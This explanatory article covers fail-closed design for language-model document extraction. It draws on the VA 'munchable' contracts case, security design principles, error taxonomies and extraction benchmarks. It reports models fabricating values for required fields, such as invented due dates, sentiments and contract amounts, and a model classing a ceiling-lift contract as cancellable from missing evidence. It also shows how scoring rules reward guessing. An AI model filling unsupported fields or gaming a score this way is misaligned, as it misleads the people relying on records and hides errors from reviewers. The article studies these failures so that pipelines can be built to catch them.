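# Failing closed in document extraction with language models: blank fields, refusals and human review

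## What does it mean for a document pipeline to fail closed?

Document extraction converts documents written for people, such as invoices, contracts, medical records and loan applications, into database fields. Many organisations now use large language models to read the documents. Other software turns the scan into characters, tells the model which fields to return, checks the answer and writes the result to the database. The model and this software together are called a pipeline. A pipeline fails closed if it withholds a value when something goes wrong or is in doubt, by leaving the field blank, marking the document as failed or handing it to a person. It fails open if it lets a value through anyway.

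Anyone who opens the record can see a blank field, but a wrong amount in the right format looks like any other amount, and the people and programs later in the pipeline will act on it. A 2025 review of contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) produced hundreds of these wrong amounts.

### The Veterans Affairs contracts

In February 2025 an executive order gave US agencies 30 days to review all their contracts. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), some of the work fell to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer who joined the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, on 17 March. In his diary, *DOGE Days*, he puts the number of active contracts at over 90,000 and describes the existing method as finding PDFs, contacting the people responsible and working out whether the department needed each contract. He had a first version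 of a script to flag contracts on his second day. The newsroom ProPublica later obtained the code and the contracts it flagged, and published its findings in June 2025.

The script made two passes over each contract. In the first, it sent a language model the opening 10,000 characters, roughly 2,500 words, and asked for the contract number, the "total contract value" and other key details. In the second, it sent the same text and asked whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for something VA could cancel. The model labelled more than 2,000 contracts munchable. Experts told ProPublica that they found the 10,000-character limit puzzling, since OpenAI offered models that accepted inputs over 50 times as long. Lavingia answered that he had to use an older model for which VA already had an agreement. The instructions also encouraged the model to give an answer. Orlando Advocate's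 *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reprints the opening prompt from ProPublica, which includes the instruction to "always provide comprehensive few-sentence descriptions" of the supplier, the service and the beneficiaries.

The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. According to ProPublica, amounts were wrong because the script sometimes used an outdated version of a contract with a misleadingly large figure, and the model sometimes picked an irrelevant number when a page contained more than one. These causes account for errors in general, but they do not explain why the same figure appeared over a thousand times. There seems to be no public explanation for that.

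A fail-closed design would have stopped at several points. The script itself cut each contract off at 10,000 characters, so it could have marked longer contracts as partly read and recorded any total missing from the opening pages as "not read". It should have left the field blank when those pages held several dollar figures and nothing identified one of them as the total. Checking the results against USASpending, the public database of federal spending, would have caught many of the remaining errors. ProPublica's experts said the extraction was unnecessary because USASpending already held the correct amounts. Even without outside data, a count of repeated values would have been enough to halt the run. Eleven hundred contracts at $34 million each come to about $37 billion, and a real set of contracts would rarely contain the same large sum that many times.

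Whether a pipeline fails closed depends on what each stage does with the blanks it receives, so a cautious model is not enough on its own. For one contract, the model returned "not found" in every field, which was correct if the text it was given held no answer. The second pass ran anyway and treated the missing information as a reason to cancel. "Without evidence that it involves essential medical procedures or direct clinical support", the model wrote, and it classed the contract as munchable on the assumption that the services were administrative. The contract paid for the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients.

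In his defence, Lavingia told ProPublica that VA terminated no contract "without human review", that staff later corrected the wrong amounts, and that he "would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says". This defence has some merit, since ProPublica found that VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts but traced no cancellation to a wrong amount. Still, a reviewer who receives a figure of $34 million with no sign that it might be wrong has little reason to check it. *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (Heckman, 2026) reports that a later study by VA's inspector general found the reviews ran under strict deadlines, though they generally met the requirements for terminating a contract.

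The same inspector general found that incorrect contract values had also reached Congress. According to Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026), VA told Congress in May 2025 that it had terminated contracts worth $120.9 billion. The list included 16 contracts valued at $1 billion or more, but none of them was worth more than $150 million. VA had valued one at over $21 billion when it was worth about $74 million. A contracting official blamed a dashboard that had miscalculated the values. The dashboard was ordinary software, so these errors are not evidence against the language model. But they show the same gap at the last stage, because a rule that held any contract valued at $1 billion or more for human review would have caught all 16.

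The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1103* lists the case under "lack of capability or robustness", a label assigned by automatic classification. That label explains at most half of what went wrong. A better model would have misread fewer contracts, but the script was designed to request a verdict even when a contract's contents were unknown, and a stronger model would have received the same instruction.

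### One invoice, stage by stage

To illustrate the stages, suppose a dental clinic receives a scanned one-page invoice from a supplier. It shows the supplier's name, the invoice number 2291, the date 3 March 2026 and a total of €1,840.00, but no due date. The footer reads "payment terms as agreed".

**Text recognition.** Software converts the image into characters and usually records each one's position on the page. Errors can enter here without warning. For example, a smudged 8 may be read as a 3, which turns a total of €1,840.00 into €1,340.00. A careful pipeline marks that character as uncertain when it passes the text on. It stops if a page is unreadable or missing, because later stages can't recover a page that the scanner skipped.

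The schema defines the fields that the pipeline must return, along with their types and allowed values. This one has five fields: supplier, invoice number, invoice date, total and due date. Before any invoice arrives, the schema's designer decides whether the due date may be null, an explicit statement in the output that the field has no value. If the schema allows only a date, the pipeline cannot fill in the field truthfully for this invoice, and required fields like this are a known source of invented values.

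**Model call.** The pipeline sends the recognised text and the schema to the model. The model should return four values and a null, but instead of the null it may return a guessed due date of 2 April 2026, thirty days after the invoice date. This error is hard to spot because thirty days is a common payment term, so the same guess would be right for many other suppliers. The call can also time out or return output that the next program cannot parse.

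A format check accepts 2 April because it is a real date and falls after the invoice date. A check against the source searches the recognised text for the date, finds nothing that supports it and removes the value. Designers must also decide what happens when the check itself crashes, which is easy to overlook. A pipeline that fails closed treats any unchecked value as if it had failed the check.

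**Accept or review.** The pipeline accepts the four supported fields and sends the due date to a person, who finds a sixty-day term in the clinic's agreement with the supplier. She enters 2 May and records the agreement as the source. The guess of 2 April, which assumed thirty days, would have made the clinic pay a month early. If the supplier's term had been fourteen days, the same assumption would have made the clinic pay late.

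**Posting.** The last program writes the record to the accounts database. If nobody has reviewed the due date yet, this step has to keep the null. Some import routines replace an empty date with a default such as the invoice date, and the accounts software would show the bill as overdue on the day it arrived. The ceiling-lift contract went wrong in a similar way, when one stage left a blank and the next filled it with an assumption.

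### The origin in computer security

The reasoning behind failing closed is older than language models. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles for controlling who may use stored information. One of them, which they credit to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965, is "fail-safe defaults": "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." A system that follows it denies access by default and lists the conditions for granting it, instead of granting access by default and listing the conditions for refusal.

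Their argument depends on what happens when the designer makes a mistake, which is certain to happen somewhere in a large system. If a mechanism that gives explicit permission has a flaw, it tends to refuse somebody who should have been let in. They write that this is safe because people will quickly detect it. When a mechanism that explicitly excludes people has a flaw, it tends to admit somebody it should have kept out, and nobody may notice in normal use.

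The principle applies directly to data fields. A pipeline built on exclusion accepts every value unless a check finds a fault in it, such as an impossible date or a negative total. The due date of 2 April passes because it has none of the faults the designer thought to check for. A pipeline built on permission accepts a value only when something supports it, such as a passage in the document that states it. If the designer has overlooked a case, this pipeline holds the value instead of accepting it.

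The analogy is weak in one respect. Saltzer and Schroeder could count on quick detection because a refused user complains, but a blank due date has no such user to report it. A pipeline that drops the due date from every invoice of one supplier could run for months before anyone asked why payment reminders were piling up. Withholding fields is safe only if something makes the omissions visible, such as a review queue or a regular count of blanks by field and supplier. Saltzer and Schroeder offer their principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

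The closest term to "fail closed" in later security engineering is "fail-secure". *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007; RFC 4949) defines it as ending system functions in a way that prevents the loss of a secure state when a failure occurs, even though the failure may still damage some resource. The glossary warns against the more familiar word "fail-safe", which has two opposed meanings. It can mean the same as fail-secure, or it can mean that the system protects data, property and life from damage even if that allows a security breach. In a burning building, for example, a fail-secure door stays locked, while a door that is fail-safe in the second sense opens. The glossary also lists "fail-soft", which means shutting down only the affected, non-essential functions. The clinic's pipeline was roughly fail-soft when it held back one field and posted the other four.

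So a designer has to say which state is the secure one, which is harder for data than for a door. An empty cell is not always safe. If a hospital's software shows an empty allergy field in the same way as "no known allergies", a blank could do as much harm as a false entry. The safe state for a field is better described as an explicit null with a recorded reason, which no later program or reader can mistake for a value or for a finding of "none". If a decision depends on the field, the decision needs a safe state too. For the VA contracts, that state was presumably to leave the contract running until somebody knew what it was for, but the script did the reverse, at least for the ceiling lifts.

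Shirey's proviso about damage applies here too, because an invoice that waits for a reviewer may be paid late. Failing closed causes visible delays but reduces unnoticed errors, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the field.

### Wrong values and missing values

The errors of a pipeline fall into kinds that call for different remedies, although press reports tend to put them all under "hallucination". Fabrication is the return of a value that the document does not support. Strictly speaking a misread total fits that description as well, so it is useful to keep the word for cases in which the document gives no value for the field, and to speak of misreading where the document gives one and the pipeline returns another. Omission is a blank where the document does contain a value. Abstention means declining to give a value, whether rightly or wrongly, so that every omission is an abstention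 that should not have happened. On the clinic's invoice the possibilities look like this:

| The invoice shows | The pipeline returns | Name |
|---|---|---|
| No due date | 2 April 2026 | Fabrication |
| No due date | Null | Correct abstention |
| Total of €1,840.00 | €1,340.00 | Misreading |
| Total of €1,840.00 | Null | Omission |

By these definitions, the $34 million contracts involve different kinds of error. Where the model picked an irrelevant number from a page that also gave the total, it misread the page. Where the script supplied an outdated version of the contract, the model may have read the figure correctly, and the error was in the choice of document. ProPublica writes that the model "hallucinated" the amounts, but only an amount with no basis in the text would be a fabrication. The distinction matters in practice because searching the source for the figure would catch a fabrication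 but miss the other two errors, where the number does appear in the text.

The "not found" answer for the ceiling-lift contract counts as an omission. It was wrong when judged against the full contract, which described the lifts and their use in patient care, regardless of what the first 10,000 characters contained.

### A blank field, a refused document and a technical error

A pipeline also needs to record why a field is blank. A null in the due-date field means that the pipeline read the invoice and found no due date. A refusal means that it declined to extract anything from the document, for example because the scan is illegible, somebody put a delivery note in the invoice tray, or the paper may be a forgery. A technical error, such as a model call that timed out, gives the clinic no information about the invoice. For a null, an employee checks the supplier agreement. A refused document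 goes back for a better scan or to another department, and a timed-out call only needs a second attempt. If the database stores all three as an empty cell, the employee may waste time asking suppliers for dates that are printed on their invoices.

In *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026) build a separation of this kind into a system that checks whether a patient's notes support the services on a bill. ("Contract" here means a fixed set of rules for the software.) Each bill ends in one of four states: supported, not supported, insufficiently documented, or not evaluable. "Insufficiently documented" means that the notes lack a detail the fee catalogue requires. "Not evaluable" means that the system could not reach a reliable judgment, for instance because the model failed to answer or because no version of the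 catalogue applied on the date of treatment. The model may report support or contradiction only if it quotes a passage word for word from the notes. If the passage does not occur there, the system discards the verdict and records the entry as incomplete. A bill counts as supported only if every item on it has support and every rule check has passed, so a single failed model call blocks approval. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's permission principle to billing.

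Their test also shows the limits of failing closed. They ran four openly available models on 36 bills with an invented fee catalogue, once per model, and compared the system with a plain request that asked the model to make the whole decision. With MedGemma 27B, the number of bills approved in error fell from 14 with the plain request to 5 with the system. With Gemma 4 31B, neither method approved any bills in error, but the stricter system got fewer bills right, 28 against 35. A single run on 36 constructed cases cannot settle how large these effects are. The five remaining wrongful approvals got through even though the rules required the model to quote a real passage for every item, because the system could not detect when a model drew the wrong conclusion from a genuine passage.

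### Coverage and selective risk

Since some errors will always get through, an organisation needs to measure how much a pipeline accepts and how often it is wrong when it does. Coverage is the share of fields that the pipeline accepts without human review. Selective risk is the error rate among the accepted fields only. If a pipeline handles *n* fields, accepts *a* of them, and *w* of the accepted ones are wrong, then

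coverage = *a* / *n*  and  selective risk = *w* / *a*.

Suppose that *n* is 100, that the pipeline accepts 70 fields and sends 30 to a person, and that 7 of the 70 are wrong. Coverage is 70/100, or 70%, and selective risk is 7/70, or 10%. Dividing the 7 errors by all 100 fields would give 7%, which understates the risk for anyone who relies on the accepted values.

Neither figure means much without the other. A stricter pipeline might accept only 50 of the same fields, with 2 errors among them, which lowers selective risk to 4% and coverage to 50%. Reviewers would then have to check 50 fields instead of 30, and 15 of the additional 20 would be correct, because the stricter rule held back only 5 more errors. At the extreme, a pipeline that accepts nothing has no errors among its accepted values but saves no work.

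Nulls accepted without review should be included when calculating coverage and selective risk. If the pipeline accepts the null for the clinic's due date, the field counts towards coverage and the null is correct. If it accepts a null for a total that is printed on the page, that is an omission and should count as an error. An organisation that leaves nulls out of the calculation can make selective risk look as low as it likes by leaving difficult fields blank and not sending them for review.

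Both measures also treat all fields alike. A misspelt supplier name counts as one error, and so does a $35,000 contract entered in the database as $34 million. It therefore makes sense to calculate the measures separately for amounts, dates and names, and to require a lower selective risk where a mistake would do more harm. Calculating them takes some of the manual work that the pipeline was meant to save. No reviewer sees the seven wrong values in the example, so the organisation can estimate their number only by having someone check a sample of accepted fields against the documents.

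## How often do current extractors fabricate, miss or misread values?

Most published benchmarks combine fabrications, omissions and misreadings in one score, so they don't show how often an extractor makes each kind of error. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a page on which three extractors made different kinds of error. The page is a payment notice from Medi-Cal, California's public health insurance programme, and lists three claims. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small OpenAI model, returned the words "RECIPIENT NAME" from the form as a patient's name. Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's Opus 4.8 write and run code, left out the allowed amounts. The commercial service Datalab copied each claim's status into a status field that was blank on the page. The first error is a misreading, the second an omission and the third a fabrication, but the benchmark counts them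 all as wrong.

### Two benchmarks with the same name

Two unrelated benchmarks share the name ExtractBench. The first, from Contextual AI, appeared in February 2026 and included none of the company's own products. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 35 PDF documents of five types. The schemas had from about a dozen to 369 fields, and human annotators spent 67.9 hours writing the correct answers.

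Only 107 of the 210 attempts produced valid output, meaning text that a program could parse and that fitted the schema. All 42 attempts failed on the 369-field schema, which covers the financial reports that US companies file with their regulator. The models got 4.6% of all fields right, or 28.0% excluding the financial reports, which account for 84% of the fields. Within the valid outputs, they got 72.9% of fields right, although these outputs came mostly from the easier documents.

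The zero pass rate on the largest schema provides little evidence about fabrication. In 19 of the 42 attempts the model returned nothing, and in another 20 it left a stray comma that strict parsers reject. A pipeline that fails closed would stop all of these documents, which would be expensive but would keep any invented figures out of the database. Ferguson and colleagues define omission and hallucination as separate errors, but they report only the combined pass rate in their main results.

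Ferguson and colleagues also repeated the test with constrained decoding, in which the provider's software permits only tokens that keep the output valid under the schema. Valid outputs fell from 107 to 77, partly because all three providers rejected the schema for résumés. GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements dropped from 86.9% to 70.0%. They suggest that keeping to the format may compete with reading the document, but they did not test this.

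The second ExtractBench, from July 2026, is the source of the Medi-Cal page. Its authors work for LlamaIndex, which sells the extraction service LlamaExtract, and a version of LlamaExtract came first. They published the data and the scoring code, so others can check the ranking. The benchmark has 370 documents of 67 types, and the authors ran 14 systems on them in June and July 2026. They score each document by F1, which combines precision (the share of returned values that are right) with recall (the share of expected values that the system returned correctly). If a system returns *M* values, the answer key holds *G*, and *C* of them match, then

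F1 = 2*C* / (*M* + *G*).

The table gives the average F1 (in percent) for seven of the systems and the number of documents for which each produced no usable output.

| System | All documents | Up to 10 pages | Over 50 pages | No output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 95.6 | 96.6 | 94.4 | 0 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 93.6 | 95.7 | 78.9 | 0 |
| Reducto Deep Extract | 90.4 | 94.2 | 92.0 | 18 |
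| Qwen3.6 35B | 87.3 | 93.1 | 26.8 | 17 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 90.1 | 88.1 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.8 | 87.9 | 27.9 | 43 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 74.9 | 77.4 | 35.8 | 4 |

A document without output scores zero, the same as a document in which every value is wrong. The difference matters for a pipeline meant to fail closed, because missing documents are much easier to notice than wrong values. Claude Code returned output for 336 of the 370 documents, so its average on those was about 95.9 (87.1 × 370 / 336), slightly above the winner's average on the full set. This comparison favors Claude Code, since most of the documents it failed on had very large schemas. Still, Claude Code lost more points to missing documents than to wrong values.

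The paper reports no separate rates for fabrication and omission. The closest measure is the gap between precision and recall, which under its scoring rules can differ only for repeated records, such as the rows of a long table. On documents over 50 pages, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a precision of 83.7% and a recall of 26.5%, so most of what it returned was right, but it left out most of the rows.

The July results also supersede the February finding about large schemas. Eighteen of the documents are bundles of US tax returns with schemas of more than 1,340 fields. Qwen3.6, every version of LlamaExtract, and GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's counterpart to Claude Code, completed all 18, but Gemini 3.5 Flash returned nothing for a schema of 152 fields. The limit seems to depend as much on the software around the model as on the model. When Zhang and colleagues called Anthropic's Opus model once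 per document, without Claude Code's tools, it scored 30.1.

For real documents other than scanned forms, the benchmark's answer key provisionally includes any value or null on which several extraction systems all agreed. If every system invented the same plausible value, the benchmark could record it as correct. The 169 scanned forms are safer evidence about fabrication because a person reviewed every field.

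### Newer models on harder documents

*ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a successor from the same company, covers the models of autumn 2026. It tested 18 systems in November on 100 synthetic documents. The program that generates each document also generates its answer key, so the key does not depend on agreement between extractors. On the main measure, the share of documents with no scored errors, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 reached 61%, Codex with GPT-6 Astra 59% and LlamaExtract's most expensive version 56%.

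The average F1 of these three systems was much higher, at 93.1, 96.3 and 92.7. So an extractor can get about 96% of values right on average and still make at least one error in four out of ten documents. Different systems failed on different documents. For 91 of the documents, at least one of the 18 systems extracted everything perfectly.

None of these figures predicts performance on ordinary invoices. The authors tuned the documents until pilot extractors failed on them, then included some of those extractors in the final test. They ran each system only once per document. As in July, a failed run scores zero. Google's Gemini Argon had failed runs on 30 of the 100 documents, so its F1 of 61.8 corresponds to about 88 on the other 70.

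Many of the errors involve values that are printed in the document but no longer apply. One generated report lists a fund's holdings and then several amendments. The original table values a company at 181,170, and a later amendment, which replaces the earlier tables in full, gives 164,865. An extractor that overlooks the replacement gets 308 of the report's 3,986 fields wrong, although every wrong figure appears in the text. The outdated contract versions at Veterans Affairs caused the same kind of error. *ExtractBench Pro* reports no separate figures for this kind of error or for fabricated values.

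### Separate rates for fabrication and omission

Two rates would tell a buyer more than an F1 score, and *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Safety Data Extraction* (2026) defines both. The paper deals with safety data sheets, which list the hazards of chemicals, and uses ten of them with about 50,000 labelled fields. Its not-found rate is the share of required fields present in the sheet that the model failed to extract. Its false-positive rate is

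*FP* / (*FP* + *TN*),

where *FP* counts absent fields that the model filled anyway and *TN* counts absent fields that it correctly left empty. The denominator is important here. Suppose that a form has 100 fields, 10 of them blank, and that a model fills in 5 of the blanks. Divided by all fields, the fabrication rate is a harmless-looking 5%, but the model invented a value in half the cases where it could have done so.

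Models can miss most of the information when the answer is not a single printed value. In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) had 22 openly available models extract six kinds of information from 888 research papers. Accuracy on the year of publication reached 0.97, but even the strongest models missed about 70% of the evaluation results that researchers had recorded and 75% of the limitations. Another model, calibrated against human decisions, scored these free-text fields. An invoice total is more like the publication year, while a contract's termination conditions may be more like the limitations.

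Valid formatting is a poor guide to whether the extracted values are correct. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.4 returned valid output 99.97% of the time, but only 48.6% of its responses were right in every field. That score doesn't separate fabricated, missed and misread values.

Errors in the answer keys also make scores near 100% less reliable. In *VAREX*, Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues (2026) tested 18 vision models on 1,798 one-page forms and instructed them to return null for missing fields. On 91 of the forms, about 5%, no model got a perfect score, which they attribute largely to remaining annotation errors. A difference of one or two points between leading systems may therefore mean very little.

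### When a score rewards guessing

A benchmark also influences the systems that developers build, because they choose models and instructions that raise the score. The July ExtractBench scores a single field like this:

| The document | Right value | Wrong value | Null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a value | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves the field blank | – | 0 | 1 |

If the document contains a value, a wrong answer and a null cost the same. A wrong answer does worse than a null only if the field is truly blank. Let *b* be the probability that the field is blank and *p* the probability that the model's best guess is the right value. A null earns a point with probability *b* and a guess earns one with probability *p*, so guessing pays whenever

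*p* > *b*.

Here *p* is the chance that a value exists and the guess matches it. If *q* is the chance of a match when there is a value, then *p* = (1 − *b*)*q*, and guessing scores better on average than returning a blank when *q* > *b* / (1 − *b*). With a 10% chance that the field is blank, a guess needs to be right a little over 11% of the time when a value exists. Once the chance of a blank reaches 50%, guessing can't score better, however accurate it is.

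This rule works well for the dental clinic's missing due date, because the field is almost certainly blank and a null is the better answer. It works badly for a smudged total, where the field is plainly not blank, so *b* is close to zero. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then beats a null, even though it would put a wrong amount in the accounts seven times out of ten.

Taking points off for wrong values would change this. Suppose that a wrong value costs *c* points, while a right value still earns one and an unnecessary null earns nothing. Guessing then pays only if

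*p* > (*b* + *c*) / (1 + *c*).

If *b* is zero, a penalty of one point raises the threshold for the smudged total to 50%, and a penalty of three points raises it to 75%. A clinic could set *c* by asking how many blank totals it would fill in by hand to avoid paying one wrong bill.

Long tables have a similar problem. Under the F1 formula, adding a doubtful row raises the expected score if the row's expected share of correct cells is more than half the current F1. A system with an F1 of 90% therefore gains from any row whose cells have a better than 45% chance of being right, including some that are more likely wrong than right.

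The tested systems show no sign of exploiting these rules. Zhang and colleagues did not tune any system to the benchmark, and they told the general-purpose models to use null for absent fields. The incentive affects anyone who later uses the score to pick a model or adjust a prompt, and it adds to the pressure from a schema with required fields.

### Blurred and damaged pages

Vision models, which read the page image directly, also have a particular weakness with smudged text. They combine what is visible with what they have learned about language, which helps them read a faint word when the sentence makes it predictable. According to *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, this same reliance on language can cause errors when damage leaves little to see. Benchmark gains may come partly from exploiting regularities in language, and many test sets consist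 mostly of clean, modern pages.

Character error rate (CER) is roughly the share of characters that someone would have to correct. It is a weak safeguard for data fields because it weights all characters equally. If the clinic's invoice has 1,000 characters, misreading the smudged 8 in its total gives a CER of only 0.1% but makes the total wrong by €500.

Models may also change legible text. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) tests this by altering text, turning it into an image and checking whether the model transcribes it as written or silently corrects it. Correcting a spelling rarely matters, but "correcting" an account number or an unusual surname would replace the correct value with a more common one.

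*Seeing is Believing?* (2025) comes closest to testing whether models can detect text they cannot read. It uses identity cards, invoices and prescriptions with simulated blur, low contrast and covered areas, and pixel-level labels mark which text is still reliable. These labels make it possible to separate reading from guessing, whereas a lucky guess would count as correct under an ordinary answer key. The benchmark predates all the models in the ExtractBench papers.

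The July ExtractBench gives more recent results for poor scans, but only as combined scores. On scanned pages, Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 93.4, Qwen3.6 92.0 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 71.1. Some of that gap is unrelated to how well the systems read scans, since scanned forms can also have large schemas that some systems reject. The benchmark includes 38 documents in both clean and artificially degraded versions, which allow a more direct test of the effect of image quality.

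In one of the degraded documents, a list of parties in a bankruptcy case, Codex ran words together and garbled the e-mail addresses, errors a clerk would notice at once. Lift 9B, a small model built for extraction, changed "Philadelphia Pike" to "Philadelphia Pkwy" and the surname Gruneir to Gruner. Both of these results look like ordinary entries and would pass a format check.

A legible page can also lead to extraction errors if the file contains bad text. Scanners often add an invisible layer of recognised characters to a PDF, and this layer may contain the letter O where the page shows a zero. An extractor that relies on the hidden layer returns the wrong value, and a check that searches the same layer will confirm it. *ExtractBench Pro* deliberately includes such files.

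## Why do models fill in fields that the document cannot answer?

A model can misread a smudged total, but the dental clinic's invoice has no due date to misread. If someone asked for the due date in conversation, many models would say the invoice doesn't give one. The same model may return 2 April 2026 when a pipeline asks it to fill in a due-date field.

Developers train language models to follow a requested format, because a program cannot use a reply that it cannot parse. They also train them to admit when information is missing, though with less consistent results. These two behaviours don't conflict on most documents, but when a schema accepts only a date and the invoice has none, the model must either break the format to say so or invent a date.

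### How constrained decoding removes a refusal

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) describes constrained decoding as masking the tokens that would break the schema. When OpenAI added a feature of this kind to its service in August 2024, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that tools for openly available models could already do the same. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* tells developers that they need not worry about the model "omitting a required key".

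The effect on a missing due date is easy to work out. Suppose that the model has reached the value of that field. It gives a probability of 70% to tokens that would begin an explanation such as "not stated", 20% to null and 10% to tokens that begin a date. The software removes the forbidden tokens and rescales the others so that they add up to 100%. If *A* is the set of allowed tokens, each token *t* in it gets the new probability

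*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / Σ *p*(*a*), summed over all *a* in *A*.

Suppose the model gives a date a probability of 10% and a null 20%. If the schema allows only a date or a null, those probabilities rise to 33% and 67%. If the schema allows only a date, the probability of a date rises to 100%. The database then holds a well-formed date, and the record looks the same as it would if the model had originally given a date a probability near 100%.

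The model also cannot refuse in prose, because its first token has to open a record in JSON, a text format that programs commonly use to exchange data. OpenAI offers developers a separate signal for refusals, but it describes these as refusals on safety grounds. A missing due date raises no safety issue, so the model cannot report that the date is missing unless the schema's designer has provided a way to do so.

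Vendors differ in how strictly they enforce a schema, and many developers only describe the schema in the prompt, without constraining decoding. A model can then still decline to answer by breaking the format, and some models do.

### The same question in three formats

In July 2026 an independent researcher tested how much the format matters. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) gave thirteen models social-media posts with their engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any replies, and asked how people had reacted. Any concrete description of what people said or felt had to be invented, so a program could score the JSON answers by checking whether the fields contained one.

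Each model answered in three formats. The first was two to four sentences of prose, which a second language model scored. The second was a JSON schema in which every field had an escape value, either "insufficient evidence" or null. The third was a JSON schema whose required fields had no escape value: a sentiment from a closed list, a list of themes with a minimum length, and a representative reaction. In both JSON formats, the prompt described the schema, but the software did not enforce it. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained a fabrication. Most cells are based on 40 trials.

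| Model | Prose | Schema with escape values | Schema with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Seven other open models | 82–100 | 98–100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case. It fabricated every time with required fields, but only once in forty trials in prose and never with escape values. With required fields, for instance, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never received. Usman had set its reasoning effort to high, so a lack of thinking time probably doesn't explain the fabrication.

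Usman concludes from results like this that the form itself causes hallucination. The evidence is strong for GPT-5.5 but much weaker for most of the other models. The seven open models in the last row already fabricated in at least 82% of their prose answers, so the schema could add little. Sonnet did slightly worse in prose than in JSON. A better schema would not have stopped these models from inventing a public reaction, since they also did so in prose.

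The three Claude models behaved differently. Sonnet filled in the required fields in 90% of trials. Haiku refused in all 40, each time explaining in prose why it could not fill them in honestly. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials and fabricated in 13%. Haiku fabricated in 58% of trials when it had an escape value and in none when it had no honest option, so adding escape values would have made its output parseable but much less truthful.

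A program that expects JSON will treat a refusal in prose as a crash. This is still failing closed, provided the pipeline stops there and doesn't substitute a default. The models could refuse in prose only because decoding was unconstrained. Usman did not test the Claude models under constrained decoding, so Haiku's 0% may not hold in a pipeline that enforces the schema.

### Fields that leave no room for a disclaimer

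Usman repeated the test with 20 support tickets that gave the customer's plan, the priority and the number of earlier contacts, but had the note "call audio not transcribed" in place of the customer's words. GPT-5.5 again fabricated in 0%, 0% and 100% of trials across the three formats. This time Usman also counted fabrications by field. With required fields, GPT-5.5 invented a customer sentiment in 20 of 20 trials, usually inferring frustration from the high priority and the earlier contacts. It invented entries in the list of complaints in 3 of 20. It never invented a customer quotation, because that field accepted any text and the model wrote "no quote available" into it.

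When a field accepts only values from a closed list, such as "positive", "negative" and "mixed", any value the model chooses makes a claim. Fields for dates or amounts presumably work the same way, although Usman did not test one. If the clinic's schema stored the due date as free text, the model could write "as agreed", which is what the invoice says, but in a field that accepts only calendar dates it has to enter a specific day.

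The Claude models fabricated nothing about the customers in any format. Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose in all 20 trials with required fields. Opus returned valid JSON that a program could parse, but with its own structure, containing the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. When Usman supplied the transcript, all four closed models filled in every field correctly, so the refusals were due to the missing evidence rather than a general reluctance to answer.

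### When an instruction loses to the schema

Telling a model not to guess may not stop it from making up values for required fields. Usman added an instruction that forbade inferring sentiment and asked for an explicit statement when there was no reaction data. The instruction cut fabrication from 39% to 4% in an earlier version of the task that used prose. With required fields, it made no difference for four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5, which still fabricated every time. Opus did well with or without the instruction. Microsoft's small Phi-4 model went from 100% fabrication to none by returning null in every field, even though the schema did not allow nulls.

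With ten trials per model, this test can show a large failure but not a precise rate. It still points to the risk that a team could see its instruction work in a chat window, then connect the same prompt to a schema under which the instruction no longer has any effect. Usman's instruction test used required fields, so it doesn't show how well the same instruction would work alongside escape values.

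*PhantomFill* has other limitations. One person designed and ran it, and its documents are synthetic, in English, and drawn from only two settings, neither of which resembles an invoice or a loan file. Because sentiment is a judgment, a model may treat a sentiment field as a request for its best estimate, which is less likely with an invoice number. With 40 fabrications in 40 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from 91% to 100%, which is narrow enough to support GPT-5.5's reversal but too wide to rank models a few points apart. Usman also reached the closed models through the coding tools Codex and Claude Code, which may add their own instructions. Usman expects that any such instructions reduced the measured effect, but they could equally have encouraged the models to produce output that a program can use.

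### Escape values under constrained decoding

In the main test, the models were asked to follow a schema but not forced to, so Usman ran a further test with the schema enforced on five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Without escape values, the models fabricated answers in 98% to 100% of trials. When the software allowed the escape values "insufficient evidence" and null, they fabricated answers in every trial. In about 200 trials, no model used an escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction, though two models used one for the level of controversy, 12 times in all. These answers typically called the mood positive, listed three themes, quoted an invented reaction and then gave the controversy as "insufficient evidence".

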